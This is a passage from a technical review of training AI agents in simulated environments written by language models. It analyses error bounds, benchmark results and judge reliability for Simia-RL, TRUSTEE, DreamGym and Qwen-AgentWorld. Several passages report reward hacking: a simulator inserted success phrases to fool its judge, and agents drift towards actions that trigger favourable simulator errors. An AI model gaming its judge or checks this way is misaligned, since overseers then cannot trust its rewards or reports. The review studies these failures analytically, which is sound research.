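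$$|R_{\text{sim}} - R_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; |R_{\text{sim}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[f]| \;+\; |\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f]|$$

The first term comes from the judge and has an upper limit of $\delta$. For the judge in the examples, $\delta$ is 0.014 because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. Without any cancelling, $\delta$ would be 0.056, the share of all attempts that this judge gets wrong.

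The second term comes from the simulator. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, its two averages can differ by at most the distance between simulated and real trajectories. (The general rule, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses, multiplies half the range of the function by the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

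It remains to bound that distance by the error in a single response. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance, at any step, between the simulator's response and the real one, given the same history. For software that always responds in the same way to the same situation, $\varepsilon$ is simply the chance that the simulator writes something else. Now take an attempt of $H$ steps on the real applications and let the simulator write only the last response. Everything before it is unchanged, so the probability of any event shifts by at most $\varepsilon$. Letting the simulator write the second-to-last response as well adds at most another $\varepsilon$, because the last one comes from the same simulator in both cases. After $H$ replacements the whole attempt is simulated, and the total shift is at most $H\varepsilon$. Therefore

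$$|R_{\text{sim}} - R_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; \delta + H\varepsilon$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Kearns and Singh assumed that the agent sees the whole state, but an office agent doesn't, so the derivation here uses the history of the attempt instead. Otherwise it follows *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), which first compares whole trajectories and then breaks the difference down by step. In many textbook versions, the bound grows with the square of the number of steps, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out for the usual discounted form. Those versions allow a reward at every step, so one early mistake can affect all later rewards, whereas with a single final reward a mistake can change the total reward by at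 most 1.

For a ten-step task with a 2% error per step and the judge above, the agent's average reward in simulation can differ from its true success rate by at most 0.056 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.256, assuming errors don't cancel. If the agent earns an average of 0.60 in simulation, its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.86.

A slightly tighter limit follows from the chance that all $H$ responses match, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. The simulator's part is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, or 0.183 in the example. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show for the discounted case that the original lemma is already the best possible straight-line bound for small errors, so better mathematics would not help much. The simulator's part grows quickly with longer tasks:

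| Error per step | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Comparing an agent before and after training doubles the limit, because the gap between simulated and real success rates can go in opposite directions for the two versions. Even with a flawless judge, the simulator's error would have to be below 0.35% per step on ten-step tasks to guarantee that a seven-point gain in simulation means any gain on real software. A language model is unlikely to meet that standard across a whole office suite.

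These worst cases assume that every wrong response ruins the attempt, but an agent can often recover from one or never use the wrong detail. Differences in wording inflate the limit even more. If the real calendar returns "Event created" and the simulator writes "The meeting is now on the calendar", the two responses never match, so the distance is 1 although nothing has gone wrong. The limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ counts differences in meaning and the agent treats both wordings alike.

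### Drift into poorly simulated situations

The simulator's per-step error depends on what the agent does. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with an error averaged over the situations the policy meets in the simulator, so the average changes as training changes the policy.

Suppose a simulator is wrong in 1% of ordinary calendar steps but in 20% of steps that change a repeating event. If an untrained agent makes such changes in 5% of its steps, the average error is about 2%, and the limit for a ten-step task is about 0.20. If training raises that share to 50%, the average error is 10.5% and the limit exceeds 1, so it is no longer informative. The simulator has not changed, so a test on the untrained agent's trajectories would still give about 2%.

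*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the lemma with a separate term for this effect. The term grows with the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the simulator's training data. When the simulator is a general-purpose model such as o4-mini, no developer has a list of the office situations in its training data, and nobody can predict where its knowledge of a particular application ends.

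When the simulator errs in the agent's favour, the attempt is more likely to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces the actions that led to the error. GRPO also discourages actions that lead to errors against the agent, because those attempts tend to fail. Over many updates, this systematically steers the agent towards actions that trigger favourable errors, much as it learns phrases that raise the judge's score. The penalty for diverging from the reference model slows this down, but its weight in Simia-RL is small.

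A judge may also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even with no false negatives, $1-a-b$ would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. The test used separate models rather than one policy during training, and Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how often a policy finds a judge's exploitable errors as it trains.

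### One model in both roles

The limit $\delta + H\varepsilon$ holds whether or not the judge and the simulator are the same model, but a shared model tends to make $\delta$ larger where the simulator is wrong. If the simulator confirms an impossible action in 5% of attempts, a judge that misses 5% of these cases, independently of the simulator, lets through 0.25% of all attempts. If the judge is the same model and confirmed the action because it misunderstands the application, it will probably miss most of these cases, and the share let through approaches 5% of all attempts, twenty times as many.

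A second model helps only if it provides information that the first one doesn't. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

### The case against realism

Two groups have argued that a simulator can be wrong about the world and still train a good agent. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* presents TRUSTEE, in which one small model writes the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and judges the result. The simulator only needs to give "reasonable and consistent" feedback. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle and the simulator invents light rain and 52 °F, the real temperature hardly matters, because the agent still has to choose the weather tool, pass the right city and date, read the fields and base its answer on them.

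TRUSTEE's theoretical argument is that the environment can teach the agent something even if both are the same model, because the environment has information the agent lacks. The model that plays the environment sees what the user really wants, a description of the user and the tool calls the task should need, while the agent sees only the conversation. The paper splits the agent's improvement into a part transferred from a stronger model and a part that comes from this setup. It gives three reasons why the second part should be positive: the hidden information shapes the feedback, checking a solution is easier than finding one, and the prompts lead the agent into unusual situations. The paper calls these conceptual justifications and does not claim a proof.

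The argument is sound for the task itself, because TRUSTEE's model invented the user's wish and so can't be mistaken about it. But the hidden information covers only the goal and the expected calls, not how a particular application behaves. If the agent and the environment are the same model, neither has information about whether the real calendar rejects overlapping meetings. The improvement cited in the argument is also an increase in this environment's reward, which a lenient judge inflates.

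Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, make a similar claim for DreamGym, a system in which one model writes both the next state and the reward. In their view, agents need interaction data that is "sufficiently diverse, informative, and causally grounded", and perfect realism is unnecessary. They back this with a theorem, which guarantees improvement in the real environment if the gain in simulation exceeds two penalties. One limits how far the policy moves in an update. The other is

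$$2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the error in the rewards, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $\varepsilon_P$ the total variation distance between real and simulated transitions. Chen and colleagues conclude that strict fidelity is unnecessary. Yet $\varepsilon_P$ is itself a strict measure of fidelity, taken at the worst combination of state and action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which corresponds to roughly ten steps, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$, the transition part of the penalty alone is 7.2, in tasks where DreamGym pays at most 1 for success. The theorem doesn't show that training will fail, but it can't support the claim that errors of this size are harmless.

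It does support leaving out irrelevant detail. Chen and colleagues reduce the real and simulated environments to short text descriptions before comparing them, so a web page becomes a list of its useful elements. This comparison ignores errors in page headers and layout but fully counts errors in the consequences of an action. DreamGym also keeps past trajectories as examples for its simulator and adds new ones as the agent changes, which should reduce drift. But during purely simulated training, the new trajectories come from the simulator itself, so they can make its responses more consistent without making them more correct.

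There is therefore a strong case that an agent can learn to choose tools and fill in arguments without a realistic simulation. It can find the right tool and the right recipient in the request and the list of tools, both of which are correct in simulation, so the best action is the same as in reality even though the reward may differ. For example, if the simulated calendar contains an invented meeting at two o'clock, the agent can still practise finding it and copying the time into an e-mail.

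Even the arguments of a tool call can depend on rules that only the application enforces. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones. The tested models often understood the request and chose the right tool but passed the values in the user's language, which the software did not accept. A simulator that understands Chinese may accept these values, in which case training gives the agent no incentive to translate them.

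The case is weaker for edits to stored data, where each response must agree with all earlier changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models as simulators, notes that free-form text does little to keep a state consistent or complete. It also cites single-step accuracies of about 99% in structured text games. At 99% accuracy, about 40% of fifty-step attempts would contain at least one wrong response if errors were independent. In TRUSTEE's experiments, tools with a stored state brought smaller gains, although the collection of tools was also much smaller.

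The argument is weakest for hidden rules, where a consistent error does more harm than an inconsistent one. OfficeBench, for example, requires agents to convert PDFs before editing them. If the simulator rejects direct edits only some of the time, converting first still earns more reward on average, but if it always allows them, the agent learns to skip the conversion every time.

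## Training experiments: agents trained in simulation and tested on executable software

The limits in the previous section allow almost any outcome on long tasks, so the value of simulated training has to be measured by experiment. The most informative experiments train an agent against a language model and then test it on software that executes its actions, where simulator or judge errors in the agent's favor can no longer raise its score. Besides ZeroSearch, four projects have done this, and their agents mostly improved. However, only one of the four used a benchmark consisting entirely of office tasks, and its comparison with conventional training depends on the results of about five tasks.

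### Simia-RL on OfficeBench

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning twice, once in simulation and once in the executable OfficeBench. These are the shares of test tasks that the agent passed, in per cent:

| Stage of training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| SFT on the 76 recorded trajectories | 35.3 | 16.4 |
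| SFT on 30,000 simulated trajectories | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the executable environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating simulated trajectories, which added 30 points on two-application tasks and 16 on three-application tasks. Reinforcement learning in simulation then added about 7 points on each. In the executable environment, reinforcement learning added only 3.0 and 1.3 points.

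The agent trained in simulation therefore finished 3.9 and 5.9 points ahead, which is only about five more tasks out of 106 if the test sets had 51 and 55 tasks, as most of the scores suggest. On the 51-task set, 64.7% would be 33 tasks and 60.8% would be 31. On the 55-task set, which used three applications, 34.5% would be 19 tasks, but 28.6% falls between 15 and 16. The SFT score of 57.8% also falls between whole numbers, at about 29.5 tasks, so some figures may be averages over repeated tests of the same agent.

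Treating the two agents' results as independent samples gives a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points for the lead on the two-application set and ±17 points on the three-application set. For both sets combined, the lead is 4.7 points, with a margin of ±13 points.

Both agents faced the same tasks, so it is fairer to count only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. In the most favourable case, the agent trained in simulation solved every task the other agent solved, plus five more. Even then, if two equally good agents differed on five tasks, the same agent would solve all five in one comparison out of sixteen ($2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

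The gain of seven or eight tasks over the SFT agent might be more reliable. If the agent gained eight tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If it gained fifteen and lost seven, which is at least as plausible after 64 updates, the figure is about 13%.

These calculations leave out the randomness of training. Reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds produce different agents, and Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. They plot scores during training, and the agent trained in simulation stays ahead on three-application tasks throughout. But neighbouring points come from nearly identical weights, so they add little independent evidence.

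Simulated reinforcement learning also helped slightly in customer service. On τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.3% to 41.5% on airline tasks and from 40.9% to 44.0% on retail tasks. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, rose from 46.7% to 49.0% on airline tasks and from 51.9% to 52.9% on retail tasks. The airline gains amount to about one task each. Still, scores rose in all six comparisons with an SFT agent (two on OfficeBench, four here), which makes it less likely that the reinforcement learning had no effect. These comparisons come from only three training runs, however.

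Training in simulation did about as well on OfficeBench as training in the executable environment. This result is useful if the simulator is easier to set up, but the numbers are too small to show that simulation is better.

### Better error messages or unearned hints

The lead is so uncertain that it may not be real. Li and colleagues treat it as real and attribute it to the simulator's more specific error messages, such as the warning about a lunch break. This explanation makes sense for GRPO, which needs differences in reward within a group. With specific messages, the agent may succeed in a few of the sixteen attempts at a task where terse messages would leave it stuck in all of them.

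Another interpretation is that the simulator does part of the agent's work. Mentioning the lunch break does more than improve the wording, because it gives the agent information from a calendar it hasn't read.

The final test, on the executable OfficeBench, gives no such hints, and the agent trained in simulation still scored at least as well as the agent it was compared with. Any bad habits it learned from the hints must therefore have lowered its score less than the rest of its training raised it. But an average over 106 tasks can hide harm to some of them. The agent could have become worse at tasks where it has to check a calendar first and better at tasks that only require the right sequence of applications.

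The reward may also have differed between the two runs. Li and colleagues do not state what scored the attempts in the executable run. If OfficeBench's own checks did, the runs had different judges as well as different environments. A language model judge that passed some unfinished work would have given mixed rewards on tasks where a strict check would fail every attempt. The agent trained in simulation would then have had more to learn from, which could have helped or harmed its training.

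Two more training runs would help decide between these explanations. In one, the executable environment would return specific error messages that contain only what the application would reveal. The lead should then disappear if it came from better messages. The other would remove the task from the simulator's prompt, making it harder for o4-mini to steer the agent towards the goal.

### TRUSTEE's tasks and curriculum

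Simia-RL still needs existing tasks and a commercial model. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUSTEE, which needs neither and uses Qwen3-8B to run the entire environment. The only outside material is a collection of tool descriptions from commercial web services in 49 categories, such as weather, social media and shopping. TRUSTEE uses only the tools' names and parameters, so the tools themselves don't have to run.

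For each task, a program samples up to ten tools. Qwen3-8B then writes a goal, a description of the user, the user's first message and a list of one to three expected tool calls. The agent attempts the task eight times, with Qwen3-8B playing both the user and the tools. Qwen3-8B then judges each attempt, using the goal and the expected calls, and gives it 1 if it meets all the criteria, 0 if it meets most of them and −1 otherwise. A separate program gives −1 to any attempt without a tool call, which prevents the simplest false successes.

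A level from 1 to 100 sets the difficulty of the tasks. After each batch, it rises by 3 if the average reward is above 0.5 and falls by 3 if the average is below 0. Higher levels bring more tools, longer conversations, vaguer users and shorter instructions for the agent. The judge also becomes stricter. At the lowest level it checks only whether the agent met the user's goal, and at the highest it also requires correct use of the expected tools, no invented facts, no redundant calls and an efficient solution. To keep the tasks varied, the program has a 50% chance of choosing a task's settings at random from those up to the current level.

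In the runs that Tang and colleagues describe, the difficulty reached its maximum about halfway through the 200 training steps. Because the difficulty depends on the judge's average reward, a lenient judge would reward bad work and also move the agent to harder tasks too soon.

### TRUSTEE's results

Tang and colleagues tested their agents on BFCL, which has two single-turn parts called Non-Live and Live and a multi-turn part, and on the three domains of τ²-bench. The comparison includes two methods that train in environments built as code by proprietary language models (EnvScaler and AWM) and two that use existing annotated data (Tool-N1 and ToolRL). For Qwen3-8B, which is also the model behind the simulated environment, the scores were:

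| Training | Non-Live | Live | Multi-turn | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.77 | 80.31 | 39.88 | 24.00 | 42.98 | 15.79 |
| TRUSTEE | 89.65 | 82.16 | 46.38 | 26.00 | 45.61 | 17.54 |
| EnvScaler | 87.42 | 81.20 | 44.50 | 24.00 | 42.11 | 8.77 |
| AWM | 87.52 | 80.46 | 39.75 | 30.00 | 36.84 | 12.28 |
| Tool-N1 | 87.83 | 78.90 | 44.38 | 28.00 | 36.84 | 10.53 |
| ToolRL | 88.77 | 81.20 | 41.25 | 22.00 | 16.67 | 14.04 |
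| Simia-RL | 32.40 | 46.20 | 2.00 | 38.00 | 35.09 | 3.51 |

The multi-turn gain is the best supported. All the multi-turn scores are multiples of one eighth of a point, which is consistent with 800 tasks. If so, TRUSTEE's agent solved about 52 more tasks than the untrained model. Accounting only for sampling error, the true gain would be between roughly 2 and 11 points. On τ²-bench, the agent solved one more airline task, three more retail tasks and two more telecom tasks, which could easily be chance.

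EnvScaler's retail score is 42.11 in the main results but 4.39 in the appendix, which repeats those results with confidence intervals. The appendix gives no explanation for the difference.

The effect depends heavily on the agent. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no post-training, went from 8.38 to 83.92 on Non-Live and from 4.74 to 72.54 on Live, but only from 0.00 to 7.88 on multi-turn tasks. It initially failed more than nine in ten single-turn tasks, probably because it hadn't learned the required format, which a model can learn in any environment that rejects malformed calls. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model with post-training, gained 3.5 points on multi-turn tasks and 7.0 on telecom tasks, lost 0.8 on Live and stayed the same on airline tasks. With this agent, EnvScaler did better than TRUSTEE in four of the six columns.

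Tang and colleagues trained each agent only once because of the cost, and their confidence intervals account only for the sampling of test tasks. The variants they tested suggest that training runs can differ a great deal. When they gave the agent the maximum number of tools from the start, multi-turn accuracy ended at 27.38, far below the untrained model's 39.88. With shorter conversations, it ended at 35.88. The default settings beat all sixteen variants on all three parts of BFCL, which is a little suspicious. If some of the changes were harmless, at least one variant should have come out ahead somewhere by chance. Either every component matters, as Tang and colleagues conclude, or they chose the default settings partly after seeing the scores. They don't explain how they chose them.

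Using a larger model to run the environment did not help much. When Qwen3.5-397B replaced Qwen3-8B in that role, the Qwen3-8B agent scored 41.25 on multi-turn tasks, five points lower, while the 4-billion-parameter agent scored two points higher. Tang and colleagues suggest that compressing the large model to save memory may have worsened its performance.

Training the Qwen3-8B agent with TRUSTEE took 30 hours on eight H20 graphics processors, four for the agent and four for the environment. EnvScaler took 170 hours on the same eight processors, so executable environments are not always faster. Each TRUSTEE run used roughly a hundred million tokens from the environment model. This is affordable with a local model, but the cost kept Tang and colleagues from trying a proprietary one.

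### The Simia-RL score of 2.00

In the last row of the table, the untrained Qwen3-8B solves 39.88% of the multi-turn tasks, and the Simia-RL version solves only 2.00%. According to the appendix, Tang and colleagues did not run Simia-RL themselves, because the calls to o4-mini were too expensive. Instead, they downloaded an agent that the Simia project had released, which had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning for customer service, and tested it on BFCL.

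Simulated reinforcement learning is therefore only one possible cause of the fall. Li and colleagues had generated 90,000 SFT trajectories about airlines and shops for customer service, and heavy imitation in two narrow domains can damage a model's other skills. A format mismatch is another possible cause. Several of the other trained models scored nearly zero in BFCL's standard mode, so Tang and colleagues tested those by describing the tools in an ordinary prompt instead. Their table doesn't mark Simia-RL as tested this way. Testing the SFT version of the same agent on BFCL would show how much of the fall came before reinforcement learning.

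Even in customer service, the two groups' results differ. Li and colleagues report that training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.0% to 49.0% on airline tasks and from 31.6% to 52.9% on retail tasks. When Tang and colleagues tested the released agent, it scored higher than the original model on airline tasks (38.00% against 24.00%) but lower on retail tasks (35.09% against 42.98%). Both groups used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, so the difference probably comes from other settings, such as prompts, tool format or turn limits. Because the effect on retail tasks changes sign between the two set-ups, these results are weak evidence that the agent became better at customer service in general.

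### A simulator trained on recorded software

o4-mini and Qwen3-8B are general models that picked up what they know about software along the way. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models specifically to predict what software returns, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. These simulators, also called Qwen-AgentWorld, cover web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android, web browsers, desktop systems and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to applications.

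The training data consist of more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. In the first stage, the models learned from these recordings and from texts on fields such as law, medicine and finance, because a simulated hospital system, for example, must also be medically accurate. Many tools return output that just repeats their input, so the training program ignored most of these outputs and kept only 5% of those that repeated the input most closely. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples in which a model reasons about the current state before predicting what the environment will return.

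The third stage was reinforcement learning on 92,308 recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, the simulator predicted one observation, and a judge model scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For part of the data, a program also checked the prediction. The combined reward weighted the judge's score nine times as heavily as the program's result.

During this stage the simulator learned to exploit its judge by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more accurate. The Qwen Team responded with the program checks and with stricter rules for the judge, which required an exact match for content that has only one right value. Such phrases would be especially harmful in an office simulator, because the agent's judge would take them as evidence of success.

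The Qwen Team tested whether agents benefit from such a simulator using OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose tasks include scheduling, sorting e-mail, managing files, coding and using a browser. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw. The team created 4,000 simulated tasks from a small number of real trajectories. Each task had a detailed initial state (installed applications, files, account settings) and a list of conditions that should hold at the end. These conditions determined the reward, but in describing the experiment, the team does not name the model that applied them.

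Training with the 397-billion-parameter simulator raised the score of the agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests for OpenClaw agents. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as simulator produced almost no improvement, with scores of 66.7 and 47.8. TRUSTEE also did not benefit from a larger environment model. Together, these results suggest that a simulator's training on recorded software matters more than its general ability, but this is only a guess because the two projects used different agents, tasks and tests.

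### Controlled perturbations

In a second experiment, the Qwen Team instructed the simulator to make tasks harder for the agent by returning occasional errors, splitting results over several pages, leaving out intermediate results or letting part of a batch operation fail. The team tested the agent on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks. Both benchmarks use programs to check the outcome, so the final score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

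| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| After training without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| After training with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The Qwen Team conclude that simulated training does not work in this domain without control. The Tool Decathlon scores support this only weakly. They are consistent with the agent solving 35, 34 and 39 of 108 tasks, so the reported drop without control is a single task. The MCPMark results are better evidence. The gain of 12.3 points has a 95% margin of about 11 points, if the results are treated as independent samples. The 9.2-point difference between the controlled and uncontrolled versions has a similar margin, so it is less certain.

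It is also unclear which part of the control helped. Besides instructions to introduce perturbations, the prompts for the controlled runs described the hidden state of the environment, such as database contents and permissions, and specified the final state that a successful attempt should produce. The Qwen Team attributes the poor uncontrolled result to a lack of grounding and calls state the bottleneck. If that is right, the accurate description of the data may have mattered most, and the perturbations may have added little. A run with the full description and no perturbations would settle this.

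The descriptions came from trajectories that stronger agents had produced in real MCP environments and that automated checks had confirmed as successful. Repeating the procedure therefore requires working software that someone has already built and connected, although simulation reduces how often the software has to run.

### Simulated against live search

The Qwen Team compared simulated and real training directly only for web search. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows, and used database queries to obtain the correct answers. One world might contain a ranking of smartphones from 2029. Because the facts were invented, the agent could not answer from memory and had to search. The simulator had to give only partial information in its search results so that the agent needed to open pages.

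The test was WideSearch, in which the agent fills in tables with information from the real web. The main score, F1, combines the share of required cells the agent found with the share of its entries that were correct. The agent scored 34.0 before training and, in separate runs, 50.3 after simulated training and 45.6 after training with a live search engine. Both runs were compared over their first 60 steps.

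The agents also learned different habits, each adapted to its training environment. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4.0. The agent trained with the live search engine went down to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. Opening more pages helps on WideSearch, where completeness counts, but it would waste time on a task that the first search result answers.

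This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the two runs used different questions as well as different search engines, and the Qwen Team had tuned the design of the simulated run to teach a particular skill. The result shows that well-planned training with a simulated search engine can beat unplanned training with a real one over a short run. A live search engine with some text removed from its results might have taught the same skill.

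The result is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' explanation for Simia-RL. They credit a simulator that gave the agent more information than the real software, while the Qwen Team credit one that gave less. The two explanations can both be right if agents learn best from clear feedback on mistakes and sparse answers to their queries. An office simulator would then clearly report a missing parameter but not mention a lunch break that the agent hasn't looked up.

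The Qwen Team also trained an agent on recordings of software, without a simulator to practise in. The agent learned by reinforcement learning to predict observations, with no tool calls and no tasks to complete. Its score then rose from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, from 39.8 to 49.4 on QwenClawBench and from 47.3 to 60.4 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. These gains are larger than those from practising in simulated OpenClaw environments, although this agent started from a lower score and had more room to improve. Someone with many recordings of real office software might do better to train the agent on them directly than to build a simulator first.

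### DreamGym and the warm start

Chen and colleagues trained the model behind DreamGym on public trajectories, including those that other groups had submitted to the leaderboard of WebArena, a test of agents on websites. Before this training, a second language model added to each recorded step an explanation of why the action led to its result. During the agent's training, DreamGym generates new variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the agent learns most from these under GRPO.

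Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym outperformed every other method they tried on WebArena by over 30%. They describe WebArena as unsuited to reinforcement learning because resetting its websites is slow and unreliable, so the result doesn't show how DreamGym compares with good training on real websites. In environments that do support reinforcement learning but are expensive to run, agents trained entirely in DreamGym matched agents trained with GRPO or PPO in the real environments.

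In the most practical result, Chen and colleagues trained agents first in DreamGym and then in the real environment. This improved performance by over 40% compared with training in the real environment from the start, while using less than 10% of the real interaction data. An office agent could likewise learn formats and sequences of actions in simulation, with little use of real software, and the final phase on that software could correct habits that depend on the simulator's mistakes. But an average score doesn't show whether a short final phase is enough to remove a well-established habit.

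### Separating the simulator from the judge

A better score after simulated training can come from the simulator's responses, the judge's rewards or the choice of tasks. Most of these experiments change all three at once. ZeroSearch is an exception. Its reward came from known answers, so when Sun and colleagues swapped simulators, only the documents changed.

Of the newer experiments, the OpenClaw one comes closest to isolating the simulator's effect. The Qwen Team replaced the simulator and apparently kept the tasks and their end conditions, so the differences of 3.0 points on Claw-Eval and 7.2 on QwenClawBench probably reflect the simulator. The effect is still not fully isolated, because applying the end conditions requires reading text that the simulator generated. A simulator that keeps better track of the files therefore also makes the reward more accurate.

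One of TRUSTEE's variations mainly affects the judge. When Tang and colleagues made the judge apply its strictest criteria from the start, multi-turn accuracy fell from 46.38 to 43.12. This result also combines two effects, because a strict judge gives fewer rewards while the agent is still weak and slows the rise in difficulty. The other variations don't isolate the judge's effect, because the same model plays every role. For example, hiding the user's goal from the model affected the simulated user, the tools and the judge at once, and accuracy fell to 43.00.

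Simia-RL and DreamGym do not estimate the judge's effect separately from the simulator's. In the missing experiment for office work, two agents would train in the executable OfficeBench, one with rewards from the benchmark's own checks and one with rewards from o4-mini. Any difference in their final scores would come from the judge, because neither agent would train in a simulator.

### How much of this is office software

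OfficeBench is the only test in this group whose applications are calendars, e-mail, spreadsheets and documents, and Simia-RL is the only project that used it. These applications are file-based and lack the permissions, synchronisation and background changes of a company's real systems. Li and colleagues report reinforcement learning on OfficeBench for only one agent. They did not try it with Qwen3-8B, whose original version scored close to zero on the test because its reasoning became long and repetitive.

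The OpenClaw tests include scheduling and e-mail, but the Qwen Team reports only overall scores, so the improvement could have come mainly from coding or file management. MCPMark has a separate score for Notion, an application for shared notes and databases that many offices use. The agent's Notion score rose from 25.0% to 32.1% with uncontrolled training and to 42.9% with controlled training. These percentages fit 7, 9 and 12 tasks out of 28.

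BFCL and τ²-bench contain no office applications, but both check stored data and so test something that office agents need. In TRUSTEE, Qwen3-8B-Base scored lower when Tang and colleagues trained it with stateful tools, which store and change data, instead of web services. Its score fell from 83.92 to 74.60 on Non-Live, from 72.54 to 51.15 on Live, and from 7.88 to 1.00 on multi-turn tasks. The collection of stateful tools was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

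The stateful version produced the weaker agent, even though another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated its simulated tools 4.82 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the original. These ratings suggest that poor simulation was not the obvious cause.

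## Tests of the simulator against executable software

A direct way to find a simulator's errors is to give a language model and a program the same action in the same situation and compare the results. This requires no agent training, so the results don't depend on a judge's rewards or a training curriculum. In the strictest test of this kind, leading models almost never altered data that should have stayed the same. But when an action should have changed the stored data, they got all of the changes right less than a quarter of the time, even though the text they returned to the agent was usually correct.

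### Recorded steps with known results

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) took its test cases from EnvScaler, one of the projects in TRUSTEE's comparison that build environments as code. Its environments include a system for managing investment funds and one for checking one-time passwords. GPT-4o-mini acted as an agent in 191 of them for up to 30 steps each. At every step, a Python program recorded the tool call, the reply, and the stored data before and after the call. The benchmark contains 400 of these steps from 167 environments.

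The model under test receives the stored data $s_t$, the tool call $a_t$ and the code that carries out the call. It returns a reply $\hat{o}_t$ and a list of changes $\hat{\Delta}_t$, each of which adds, modifies or deletes one item. A program applies the changes to $s_t$ and compares both results with the recorded reply $o_t$ and the recorded data $s'_t$:

$$\text{Feedback Match} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_t = o_t], \qquad \text{Config Match} = \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{Apply}(s_t, \hat{\Delta}_t) = s'_t]$$

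Feedback Match compares what the agent would read, and Config Match compares what the application would store. Each score is 1 if the simulator's result is identical to the software's and 0 otherwise.

This test is in some respects easier than simulating an office in Simia-RL, where o4-mini has no code to consult and must work out the current state from the task data and the history. Each test case also starts from correct data, so mistakes can't build up. The test is harder in that it requires a list of every change in a database, while in Simia-RL o4-mini only has to write a reply.

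### Accuracy when the data change

The table shows the results, in per cent, for the seven models that Liu, Hui and colleagues tested. The last column comes from a second run with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Reply correct, no change | Data correct, no change | Reply correct, with changes | Data correct, with changes | Data correct, with changes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
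| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

The near-perfect scores on unchanged data overstate the models' ability, because a tendency to leave out changes helps a model when nothing should change. Liu, Hui and colleagues found that many models predict no changes at all when the correct answer contains five or more. A quarter of the test cases involve no change, so a program that always predicted "no change" would get an overall Config Match of 25%, compared with 42.3% for the best model.

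Accuracy depends strongly on how many items a call changes. The table below gives the lowest and highest Config Match (in per cent) among the seven models, on the original benchmark and on a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes.

| Number of changes | Original benchmark | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 8–28 | 22–39 |
| 3 | 24–36 | 0–30 |
| 4 | 6–30 | 11–19 |
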